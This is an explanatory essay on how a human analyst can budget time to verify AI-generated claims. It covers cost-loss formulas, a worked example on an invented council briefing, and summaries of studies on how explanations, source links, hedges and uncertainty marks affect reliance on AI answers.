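To decide which claims to check, the analyst has to weigh how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how long it would take to find. The citations in the invented briefing are the claims most likely to be wrong, but a doubtful one that supports only a passing remark may not be worth eight minutes of her time. She may have more reason to check a copied figure that is almost certainly right, if the council's decision depends on it.

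### The cost of each choice

Let q be the probability that a claim is wrong, and L the loss if the error stays in the briefing, measured in minutes of work to fix it later. A check takes c minutes and finds an existing error with probability s, so its miss rate is 1 − s. The claim is worth v minutes to the briefing, which the analyst gives up if she cuts it.

| Choice | Expected cost in minutes |
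|---|---|
| Accept the claim | qL |
| Check it | c + (1 − s)qL |
| Discard it | v |

She picks the option she expects to take the least time. Accepting takes an expected sqL − c more time than checking, so checking beats accepting when sqL, the time she expects a check to save, exceeds c, the time the check takes. Dividing both by sL gives the break-even error rate, c ÷ (sL), above which checking beats accepting.

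This is a version of the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to Murphy's 1977 work. The model compares the probability of a loss with the cost of review as a share of the loss prevented. A wrong estimate of the probability does harm only if it changes the action taken. If the analyst thinks 20% of citations are wrong when 28% are, but would check them at either rate, her mistake does no harm. *PA-User* (2026) describes a simulated reader who chooses among the same three options based on trust, the stakes and remaining effort. This reader accepts everything when the stakes are zero, as the formula implies when L is zero.

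The formulas assume that losses can be added together, that checking never leads her to reject a correct claim, and that correcting an error takes no time once she has found it. If a correction takes r minutes, she should check when sq(L − r) exceeds c. An invented citation may have no correct version to replace it, in which case she loses the claim's value instead.

The formulas also assume that the person who does the checking bears the loss from an error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint on measuring the time that AI saves, points out that someone else often bears the loss when an error gets through. The analyst should therefore set L at the council's loss, because she would check too little if she counted only her own.

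### Applying the rule to the briefing

Suppose that every check finds 90% of errors, an error in a detail wastes 60 minutes, and an error in a decisive claim wastes 600 minutes. These figures and the checking times in the table are invented, like the rest of the briefing.

| Kind of claim (invented) | Chance of error | Time to check | Expected saving, detail | Expected saving, decisive claim | Break-even error rate, detail |
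|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied figure | 2% | 3 min | 1.1 min | 10.8 min | 5.6% |
| Recalled fact | 14% | 5 min | 7.6 min | 75.6 min | 9.3% |
| Citation | 28% | 8 min | 15.1 min | 151.2 min | 14.8% |
| Calculation | 4% | 2 min | 2.2 min | 21.6 min | 3.7% |

The analyst checks a copied figure if it is decisive but accepts it if it is a detail, because a three-minute check would then save only about one minute on average. The other three kinds are worth checking whether they are decisive or details, though for a calculation that is only a detail, checking is only slightly better than accepting. If correcting an error in that calculation took ten minutes, she would do better to accept it.

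Each of her error rates comes from only 50 checks, so the true rates could change which details she should check. At one end of the interval for copied figures, 10% are wrong and a check saves 5.4 minutes, so even a detail should be checked. Details that are recalled facts might no longer be worth checking, since at a 7% error rate a check would take five minutes and save only 3.8. Citations are the only details she should check at every error rate in their interval.

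She doesn't have to plan for the worst case, though. The expected time lost to errors is proportional to q, so she can use her average estimate of q. The cautious tally of 50 correct figures out of 52 puts the error rate at 3.8%. At that rate a check would save 2.1 minutes on average, still less than the check takes. To justify accepting decisive copied figures unchecked, she would need an error rate below 0.56%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take 538 checks in a row without an error.

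Trusting the model too much does more harm than trusting it too little. Lijo gives an example in which a checker chooses how long to look for an error and takes five minutes, on average, to find one if it exists. Someone who underestimates the error rate tenfold finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Someone who overestimates it tenfold loses only seven minutes. These figures apply when the error rate is high enough that even the overconfident checker does some checking.

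Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed 40 short financial briefs containing nine figures each. The prompt gave the cost of each lookup and of a missed error. Thirty percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt stated this rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt said 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 briefs, and 22.5% of all 40 went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. The test shows how badly a sensible rule can work with a wrong value of q, but it isn't evidence about people, because it involved one model following costs given in its instructions.

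The analyst discards a claim when it is worth less than the time she would lose by accepting it or by checking it, whichever is less. If she accepts a citation for a detail, she loses 16.8 minutes on average. If she checks it, she loses 9.7 minutes, eight on the check and 1.7 on errors it misses. She should therefore cut the citation if it is worth less than 9.7 minutes to the briefing. She loses 24.8 minutes by checking a decisive citation, but cutting it would usually mean giving up the conclusion as well.

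She can also vary how long she looks. In Lijo's model, the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with time, and the best checking time, if corrections are free, is:

κ × ln(qL ÷ κ)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error. If a check finds 90% of errors in eight minutes, κ is about 3.5 minutes. The best checking time is then about 5.5 minutes for a minor citation and 13.5 minutes for a decisive one. She would do better using these times than spending eight minutes on every citation.

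Under this model, about 5.8% of the citations used for details would still be wrong after the best checking time. That share would be the same however accurate the AI that wrote them, unless it was accurate enough not to need checking. If a better AI got only 10% of citations wrong, for example, the best check would shrink to about two minutes and still leave 5.8% wrong. The share stays exactly constant only if checking follows the assumed curve. Making checks easier lowers κ, which leaves fewer errors, so it is worth doing as well as looking for a better AI.

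### Ninety minutes for 162 minutes of checks

Checking all 36 rated claims would take 162 minutes: 36 for the copied figures, 50 for the recalled facts, 64 for the citations and 12 for the calculations. If the analyst has only 90 minutes, she can't make every check that is worth the time, so she has to rank them by their expected benefit per minute.

If she wants to catch as many errors as possible, she ranks claims by sq ÷ c. Citations come first, then recalled facts, calculations and copied figures. All eight citations and five of the recalled facts take 89 minutes, and she can expect to find:

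0.9 × (8 × 0.28 + 5 × 0.14) ≈ 2.6 errors

That is 2.6 of the 4.1 expected errors. Random checks taking the same time would find about 2.0.

Counting errors gives a wrong detail the same weight as a wrong decisive claim. To prevent the most loss, she should rank by sqL ÷ c, which puts every decisive claim ahead of every detail. Suppose the decisive claims are the four supports for the conclusion that the grant is worth its cost, plus the two copied figures behind the cost per home. Checking these takes 29 minutes. In the remaining time, she can check the other six citations, two more recalled facts and one more calculation. She expects to find 2.5 errors instead of 2.6, but prevents about 529 minutes of expected loss, compared with 499 under her first plan if its five recalled facts included the decisive one. The gain is modest because both plans check the decisive citations.

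Those two citations matter most to the conclusion. Before any checks, the chance that all four of its supports hold is 43%, if errors are independent. A citation that passes a check is still wrong if the check missed an error, so the chance that it is correct is:

0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.1) ≈ 96%

If both citations pass, the chance that all four supports hold rises to about 76%. It would have risen to 83% if the checks had confirmed the citations with certainty. There is only a 56% chance that both will pass, so she should check them early. If one fails and the conclusion can't survive without it, further checks on the other supports may be pointless. The rule doesn't account for this because it adds up losses as though each error did separate damage.

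Even the plan that finds the most errors would leave about 1.5 on average. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines how much a partial check can show about a whole answer. It uses the probability that an answer is reliable given that the check found nothing wrong, which it calls the predictive value of a pass. Adding true claims to an answer can lower this value, because a check of fixed size becomes less likely to reach an error.

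Suppose half of all answers contain exactly one error and the rest have none. A reader checks five claims at random and catches any error among them. If a ten-claim answer passes, the chance that it is free of errors rises from 50% to 67%. If a 40-claim answer passes, the chance rises only to 53%. Checking the riskiest claims first avoids part of this problem, because safe claims added to the answer go to the bottom of the list. But the analyst still shouldn't describe the whole briefing as verified after verifying only 13 of its claims.

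### Software that directs the checks

Ranking claims takes time too. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does part of it. The software marks doubtful words, sentences, passages and connections in a long answer and lists them in order of priority. It ranks individual pieces of text by the estimated chance that they lack factual support, based largely on the probabilities the model assigned to their tokens when it wrote them. Each item has a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

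Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, tested U-Lens. They imagined that they were preparing background material for a teammate and had exactly five checks for each of two answers. For one answer they had U-Lens, and for the other they had a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same estimates, so the experiment was partly a test of presentation.

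| Average result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct content, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Total time | 22.3 min | 28.8 min |
| Time per check, once chosen | 2.65 min | 3.52 min |
| Checked items judged correctly | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final note, from 0 to 5 | 3.59 | 2.75 |

With U-Lens, participants wasted almost no checks on correct content, finished sooner and wrote better notes for the teammate. They also reported less mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration. U-Lens directed participants to errors but did not clearly help them recognise those errors, since the difference in how accurately they judged the items they checked was not statistically significant.

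Nearly everything that participants checked with U-Lens contained an error, so the 72.5% is roughly a detection rate, well below the 90% assumed for the briefing. At that rate, the analyst would find about 2.1 errors instead of 2.6 under the plan with eight citations and five recalled facts, and calculations that are only details would no longer be worth checking. Participants judged in about three minutes, often with a Wikipedia page supplied, so a more careful check might find more errors. The analyst should measure her own detection rate before relying on 90%.

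Two participants may be missing from some of the results. Checks come in whole numbers, but an average of 1.75 each would mean a total of 31.5 for 18 people. For 16 people, the total would be 28.

Six participants worried that U-Lens fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention. One said that an error in an unmarked sentence would never get checked. Another found it extra work to look over the unmarked parts for anything the system had missed. The risk is greatest for omissions. U-Lens also ranks claims by how likely they are to be wrong, not by how much they matter, so a doubtful birthplace can outrank a slightly less doubtful claim that the decision depends on.

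Putting different kinds of claim on one list works only if the same score means the same thing for all of them. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Three small or older models wrote code, and two of them also solved maths problems. A program could verify only part of their work. One method divided each answer's uncertainty score by the expected effort of checking it and applied one cut-off to all answers. The other sorted the answers into four groups by expected effort and set a separate cut-off for each, so it checked roughly the same share of every group.

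On the coding problems, separate cut-offs raised the share of checked answers that were wrong by 3.4 to 17.0 percentage points. For one model, 71% of answers in the most costly group were wrong, but the scores within that group had no statistically clear relation to which answers were wrong. The single cut-off selected 15% of that group for checking, compared with 19% under separate cut-offs. On the maths problems, separate cut-offs could sharply lower the share of checked answers that were wrong, from 52% to 32% for one model with the smallest budget in the main comparison.

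Yang solved this by first trying both methods on a calibration sample. The program then used separate cut-offs only if they did at least as well on that sample and the groups differed enough in error rate and the quality of their scores. This kept most of the gains on code and avoided the losses on maths. But the measure rewards picking out wrong answers, not finding as many of them as possible, so a method could score well by checking very little.

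Once the analyst has corrected the model's confidence figures for each subtask, she can put all the claims on one list. These results don't mean that she should divide her time equally among the subtasks. If she spent 89 minutes that way, choosing claims at random within each subtask, she would find only about 2.0 errors, no better than random checks of the whole briefing.

Another way to save effort is to check some answers more thoroughly than others. *BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) describes a program that chooses one of three levels of checking for each answer about a company's financial report. It can leave the answer alone, look for obvious slips such as a figure from the wrong period, or solve the question again without seeing the first answer and compare the two. To train the program, the researchers ran all three levels on thousands of questions and recorded which level gave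 the best balance of accuracy and computation for each one. The program then learned to predict that choice from warning signs such as a dollar answer to a question about percentages.

For all six models tested, the first increases in checking improved accuracy a lot, and later ones improved it less. Selective checking often came close to the accuracy of re-solving every question in full, while using fewer tokens. Sometimes it was more accurate, which suggests that unnecessary checks had replaced correct answers with wrong ones, contrary to the rule's assumption that checks never reject a correct claim. The experiments also measured the effort of checking in tokens, not human time, and used the same model to write and check the answers, so it could repeat its own mistakes.

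The analyst can use the same idea with two levels of check. Suppose a two-minute look at whether a cited study exists finds 40% of citation errors, while the eight-minute check finds 90%. In the invented record, 17% of citations with stated confidence of 90% or more were wrong, and 45% of the others. For a detail, the expected costs in minutes are:

| Stated confidence in the citation (invented) | Accept | Quick check | Full check |
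|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 10.2 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Below 90% | 27.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |

A quick check is best for citations the model is more confident about, and a full check is best for the rest. If a conclusion depended on a citation, a reader would want the full check however confident the model was.

### When checking costs more than doing the work

Checking a model's work can take as long as doing it. In the briefing, the analyst checks a calculation by redoing it, so having the model do it first saves her no time unless she skips the check. The model can save her time on a citation, because confirming one takes eight minutes and finding a suitable study from scratch might take an hour. She can add doing the work herself to the rule as a fourth option. To compare it with the others, she adds her own time to her own chance of error multiplied by L.

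*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), on AI in research, points out that reading the sources or reproducing a result takes time even when the AI's contribution proves sound. How much time depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and how much is at stake. More capable models can help with checking, but they may also produce more connected material or take researchers into fields they know less well.

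Evidence from professional work suggests that reviewing an AI's answer takes a substantial share of the time needed to do the task unaided, though usually not all of it. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. They considered having an expert review the model's attempt, ask for another if necessary, and do the task unaided if the attempts still fall short. On the subset used for the timing estimates, according to Lijo, the expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an attempt, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce one.

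Even if every attempt were perfect, the expert would therefore finish only about 3.6 times faster, since 404 ÷ (109 + 4.5) is 3.56. If the expert accepted 39% of attempts and redid the rest from scratch, the work would go only 1.12 times faster. OpenAI's announcement had described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out review time. Experts would probably accept more of a newer model's work than they did of GPT-5's. But the upper limit on the speedup depends almost entirely on review time, so a better model can't raise it much unless its work is also quicker to review. The 109 minutes is how long graders took, and someone checking a report before signing it may need more or less time.

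*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) reports a small trial in which an AI system cut the total time needed to produce damage reports on medical devices by 30%, but review took up a larger share of that time. Writing time fell by half and document research time by a third, while the final review took twice as long. These averages come from three reports with the system and three without, so one unusually hard report could have changed them considerably.

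The best-known result in the other direction comes from an early 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities (METR, 2026). Experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. A later trial with newer tools estimated that returning developers took 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, but both intervals included zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so this later trial probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the newer data suggest a material speed-up.

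METR timed whole tasks, so its results don't show how much of the time went on checking. An average also doesn't show which tasks AI helped with. Lijo reanalysed the early-2025 data and found they were consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. Someone deciding whether to use a model for citations therefore needs timings of that specific work.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) compared how much output people would have to review in six kinds of financial document work to leave at most 1% errors. If the tool stated no confidence, they would have to review everything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and 17 of 20 configurations met the 1% target on cases not used to set the cut-off for review. Having the tool check its own work in a second pass reduced the share to 44%, but one more configuration missed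 the target. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones.

The 100% figure is too pessimistic for a user who has recorded how reliable the tools are on each kind of task. Ahuja let reviewers choose what to skip only by stated confidence, but the kind of task also helped predict whether an answer was right. The tools were right every time when extracting fixed fields and only about 80% of the time when reconciling accounts. A reviewer who had recorded that difference could have concentrated on the accounts even without confidence figures.

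Ahuja concludes that a tool can be worth using under full review if checking takes much less effort than producing the output, but not if it takes nearly as much effort as deciding. The study measured shares of output, not minutes, so this conclusion is an argument rather than a measured result. It fits the briefing, where the analyst might let the model search for studies and copy figures, but do the six calculations herself in a spreadsheet. Doing the calculations takes her the same 12 minutes as checking the model's, and if she compares her totals with the model's, she may also catch a mistake of her own.

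## Explanations, sources and highlights as aids to finding errors

Many assistants show aids for judging an answer, such as explanations, links to sources or coloured marks on doubtful words. If one of these made checking quicker or more accurate, the analyst could check more of the invented briefing in her 90 minutes. A good aid leads readers to reject more of the wrong claims while still accepting nearly all of the right ones. Overall acceptance, overall accuracy and reported trust may not show whether an aid does this.

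### What an average can hide

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 American adults to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers planted errors so that about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

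| Shown with the answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% | 46 sec |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% | 33 sec |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% | 25 sec |

The separate rates for right and wrong answers follow from the two averages, if exactly 30% of answers were wrong in each group. With k as the share of right answers accepted and w as the share of wrong ones:

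acceptance = 0.7k + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7k + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting accuracy from acceptance leaves 0.6w − 0.3. For readers with explanations the difference is 5.7 percentage points, so w is about 60%.

The differences in overall accuracy may be due to chance. But readers with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as readers with the whole article, which they offset by accepting almost every right answer. When Irons and colleagues compared the groups on wrong answers alone, the explanation group did clearly worse.

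Overall accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rarer. About 11% of the rated claims in the invented briefing are wrong. At the rates in the table, the analyst would judge 91% of claims correctly with explanations, 89% with the full sources and 84% with passages. Yet with explanations she would miss about 2.5 of the 4.1 expected errors, compared with 1.1 with full sources and 0.8 with passages. She would reject about five right claims with passages, compared with three with full sources, but rechecking a right claim takes minutes, while an error in a decisive claim would lose her ten hours by her own figures.

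The overall acceptance rate is no better as a test. The researchers treated 70% as the appropriate level because 70% of the answers were right. Readers with the whole article came close to that level, but someone who accepted 70% of the answers at random would also match it, while accepting 70% of the wrong ones. Readers with explanations rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for readers with the article, though the answers were no more reliable.

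Some of the harm probably came from how the researchers produced the explanations. They told the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. A more impartial explanation might have misled fewer people, but a user who asks a chatbot why its answer is right makes much the same request as the researchers did.

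The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, the group given the whole article was more accurate than the group given the explanation, and may also have been more accurate than the group given the passages (p = 0.08). This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because one passage can be enough to check a copied figure, while the main finding of a study may depend on paragraphs that the search didn't pick out.

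### Explanations and sources together

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their analysis plan before collecting data. Each of 308 American adults answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant that was right half the time.

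| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but that difference may have been due to chance.

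By contrast, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, a statistically clear difference. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68% to 77%, reversing most of the drop.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Careful people may click more, so comparing people randomly assigned links with those who weren't gives a safer estimate of the benefit. In that comparison, links raised accuracy on questions Theta got wrong from 19.5% to about 27%. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so this gain may be close to the best case.

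Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 70% of the self-contradicting answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose naturally rather than by design, and in only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain the gap.

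Asking for more explanation may not help either. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as requests for step-by-step reasoning or for reasons the answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

People read evidence far more readily when they can open it on the same page. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty figure and two evidence documents that opened on the same page. For every claim, 64% of participants opened both documents. Participants also had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which may have encouraged reading, so the result can't be attributed to the layout alone.

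One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

| Text shown with the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

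Explanations made no statistically clear difference to which verdicts people used, although people read considerably less when they had them. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when evidence is available. That fits the data, but the study was large enough to detect only medium-sized effects. People used wrong verdicts 4 points more often when shown explanations of the verdict, about the same as the rise Kim and colleagues found when they added explanations to bare answers. The study also cannot show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it.

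These three experiments agree more than their main results suggest. When an explanation replaced the source, readers missed most errors. When readers could open the source with a click but most did not, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers somewhat. When nearly everyone read the evidence, any effect was too small to detect. Access to the source may determine how much harm an explanation does, though no single experiment has varied access. The tasks also differed. Irons and colleagues asked whether each answer matched a particular article, which only one of their groups could open, while Theta's questions had no source text except the links. Also, participants who chose to do more research on a claim had not necessarily judged the verdict wrong.

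The fact-checking study gives another reason not to rely on reported trust. Across all participants, those who reported more trust used the AI's verdicts more (a correlation of 0.43). Within each of the three groups, the paper reports the opposite, with correlations from −0.17 to −0.35. Three negative correlations could combine into a positive one only if the groups differed greatly in average trust, and the paper found no such difference. At least one set of figures is therefore almost certainly wrong.

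### Whether a justification exposes a wrong answer

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how well a model's justifications help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Raters judge each answer first without the justification and then with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was right. They calculate the share of second judgements that were correct in each group, and the score is the average of the four shares. A rater who accepts every answer therefore scores 50%, however accurate the model is.

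Language models did most of the rating. The researchers also had 19 students judge answers to competition-level maths problems, and the models' ratings matched the students' moderately well. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the drop could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the justifications helped people who could work out the problem themselves.

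Better models didn't produce more useful justifications. In one small model, training on people's preferences made errors in school arithmetic harder to spot. Before that training, raters caught 72% of the wrong answers that had fooled them without a justification, and afterwards they caught 60%. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler, a difference that the four groups don't fully correct for.

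Rewriting the justifications in numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language lowered scores on school arithmetic for all three models tested. Adding information worked better. For maths, scores rose by 2 to 8 points when a program compared the answer with several other answers to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out disagreements. This gave no consistent gain on factual questions, but scores there rose by 3 to 9 points when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten text flagged the doubtful ones. Asking for a clearer explanation may therefore make it easier to read without helping an analyst check it.

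### Hedges and uncertainty marks

Hedging is an older way to warn readers. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. When the search engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

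The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was wrong. The hedges may have helped by prompting people to look elsewhere, since they could use any resource. They would be less helpful on a system that was nearly always right, because most of the extra doubt would be about correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether it helps to hedge only the doubtful answers. They started with the answers in which the model had least confidence and increased the share they rewrote as hedged in steps from none to all. If the model's confidence had been a good guide, hedging some of the answers should have worked best. In most cases, the best choice was to hedge all of them or none, and the gain was typically under 2 points. Confidence signals track accuracy better for some models and subtasks than for others, so this result may not hold for every one.

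An interface can also mark uncertainty within an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of doing this, with 192 people in four groups of 48. Everyone answered eight hard medical questions with the same AI responses, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole response. Another saw the response as a network, with its main claim linked to arguments for and against and an uncertainty figure on each. A third saw individual words shaded red according to the probability the model had given them. The fourth group saw no marks.

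| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| Whole response | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

Word marks raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, with an odds ratio of 1.62. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the marks didn't help people tell them apart. Readers may have assumed that unshaded words were verified, a risk that users of U-Lens also raised, but the experiment didn't test this.

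The argument network led people to look outside the response less often. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without marks (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34% (odds ratio 0.81). Their confidence in their own answers was also lower by 0.4 standard deviations. The size of the drop in clicking is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports click rates of 12% on right answers and 20% on wrong ones for the same group, which can't average 32%.

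Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the network let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. These people were no less accurate than people without marks, so either the network made up for the outside checks they skipped or those checks hadn't been helping much. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

The results apply only to the three displays tested, so they don't show that marking words is generally worse than marking arguments. The word marks came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used figures the model had stated, and each display had its own design. The researchers argue that these differences reflect how such tools really work, but a word display based on a better signal might do better.

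### Answering first and being made to pause

Other measures try to change what the reader does instead of how the answer looks. In cognitive forcing, for example, readers must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, or wait before they can accept the AI's. Zhu and colleagues' summary of earlier trials says that such measures reduced over-reliance but did not make readers better at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong.

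Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found the same trade-off with three other interventions. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance exam and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a warning to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance from which they had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

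The measures reduced reliance on bad advice but generally also reduced reliance on good advice. Only the warning improved the balance between the two, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting changed behaviour least and worsened people's impressions of the AI. Leaving out the direct answer made people better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but made them considerably slower. Participants also tended to gain more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones.

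Every group answered first, including the one with plain advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps. Bo and colleagues had participants answer first to engage them, and thought that experiments without this step could exaggerate over-reliance. A first answer also makes the effect of the advice easier to measure. If someone answers B, the AI recommends C and they switch to C, the advice probably changed their mind. Without a first answer, it's harder to tell whether someone who agrees with the AI would have given the same answer alone.

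A measure that makes readers more cautious about everything can still be worth having if the extra caution takes little time. Suppose a pause leads the analyst to reject another 10% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones, and that she checks whatever she rejects. In the invented briefing, she would make about 3.6 extra checks, only 0.4 of them on wrong claims. At 4.5 minutes each, the checks take 16 minutes. If each error in a detail would lose her 60 minutes, the checks save about 22 minutes, a net gain of six. Pausing for ten seconds on each of the 36 claims would use up that gain. Pausing only on decisive claims, where an error loses ten times as much time, would easily save more time than it takes.

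Answering first is suitable only for claims that the reader can work out without the AI. The analyst can estimate the cost per home from the report before she reads the model's figure. But she can't predict what Harlow and Pike found, and guessing might only give her a wrong answer to compare with the briefing.

### What to ask an interface to show

For each claim taken from a document, the analyst should ask to see the source passage beside it, with a link to the full document. Passages were quicker to use than the whole article and gave similar results on short answers. For summaries and findings, she should expect to open the document. The display should also give each source's name and date. Warren and colleagues withheld their sources' names, and some participants judged credibility by whether the text contained statistics, which anyone can make up.

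An explanation is safer when the reader sees the evidence first. Kim and colleagues, who ran the experiment with Theta, suggest placing sources above explanations or highlighting the sources, because a satisfying explanation may discourage people from looking further. Some participants in the fact-checking study did find explanations useful, because comparing them with the evidence exposed errors in the AI's logic. The ideal display would therefore hide the explanation until the reader asks for it, and she should ask for the case against the claim as well as the case for it. Irons and colleagues note that two-sided explanations have shown promise in earlier work, though they may not eliminate over-reliance.

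She should also ask the interface to point out contradictions, such as a total that doesn't match its parts or a different answer to the same question in another chat. Many people overlook these even when both statements are on the screen. If software has checked the claims, the display should distinguish those that passed, those that failed and those it couldn't verify, and show what the software checked them against. Uncertainty marks are useful only if the supplier can say how often marked and unmarked claims are wrong.

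An office can test an aid on old claims it already knows to be right or wrong. Two groups of staff judge the same claims, one with the aid and one without, and the office compares how many right and wrong claims each group accepts. If judgements are independent, about 30 judgements of wrong claims in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the whole article and the model's explanation. Detecting a gap of under five points, like the one between Theta's wrong answers with and without explanations, would take nearly 1,200 such judgements in each group.

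## Corroborating a claim independently

A source confirms a claim only if it didn't get the claim from the same place as the model. Otherwise the source and the model's answer will match whether the claim is true or false. To judge whether a source is independent, the analyst looks for anything that could have caused the same error in both.

### Causes of error that two sources can share

She can suppose the claim is false and ask how the same error could have reached the second source. The invented briefing gives 2015 as the year the earlier national insulation scheme closed. If the scheme really closed in 2016, the wrong year could still appear in both sources for several reasons.

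| Shared cause | How the wrong year could turn up twice |
|---|---|
| Same model | The analyst asks again in a new chat, and the model repeats what it learned in training |
| Same training data | Another company's model learned the year from the same web page |
| Same retrieved page | Two assistants search the web and open the same article |
| Same upstream source | A newspaper, an encyclopedia and a charity all copied the year from one press release |
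| A reviewer who has seen the answer | A colleague reads "closed in 2015", finds it plausible and agrees |

Ten websites that copied one press release are worth no more than the press release.

Whether a source is independent also depends on which error she wants to catch. She can still use a newspaper article from the model's training data to catch an error in the model's recall, because the article hasn't changed. But if the journalist made a mistake, the model probably learned it too, so she needs the government's closure notice to catch it.

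Later sources can repeat errors from published reports. The consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI agents in business in October 2025 and withdrew it after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero, which makes software that detects AI-written text, had found the errors, and the Financial Times verified them. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* quotes GPTZero's chief executive on "secondary hallucinations", which spread because people and AI systems treat reports from large consulting firms as credible.

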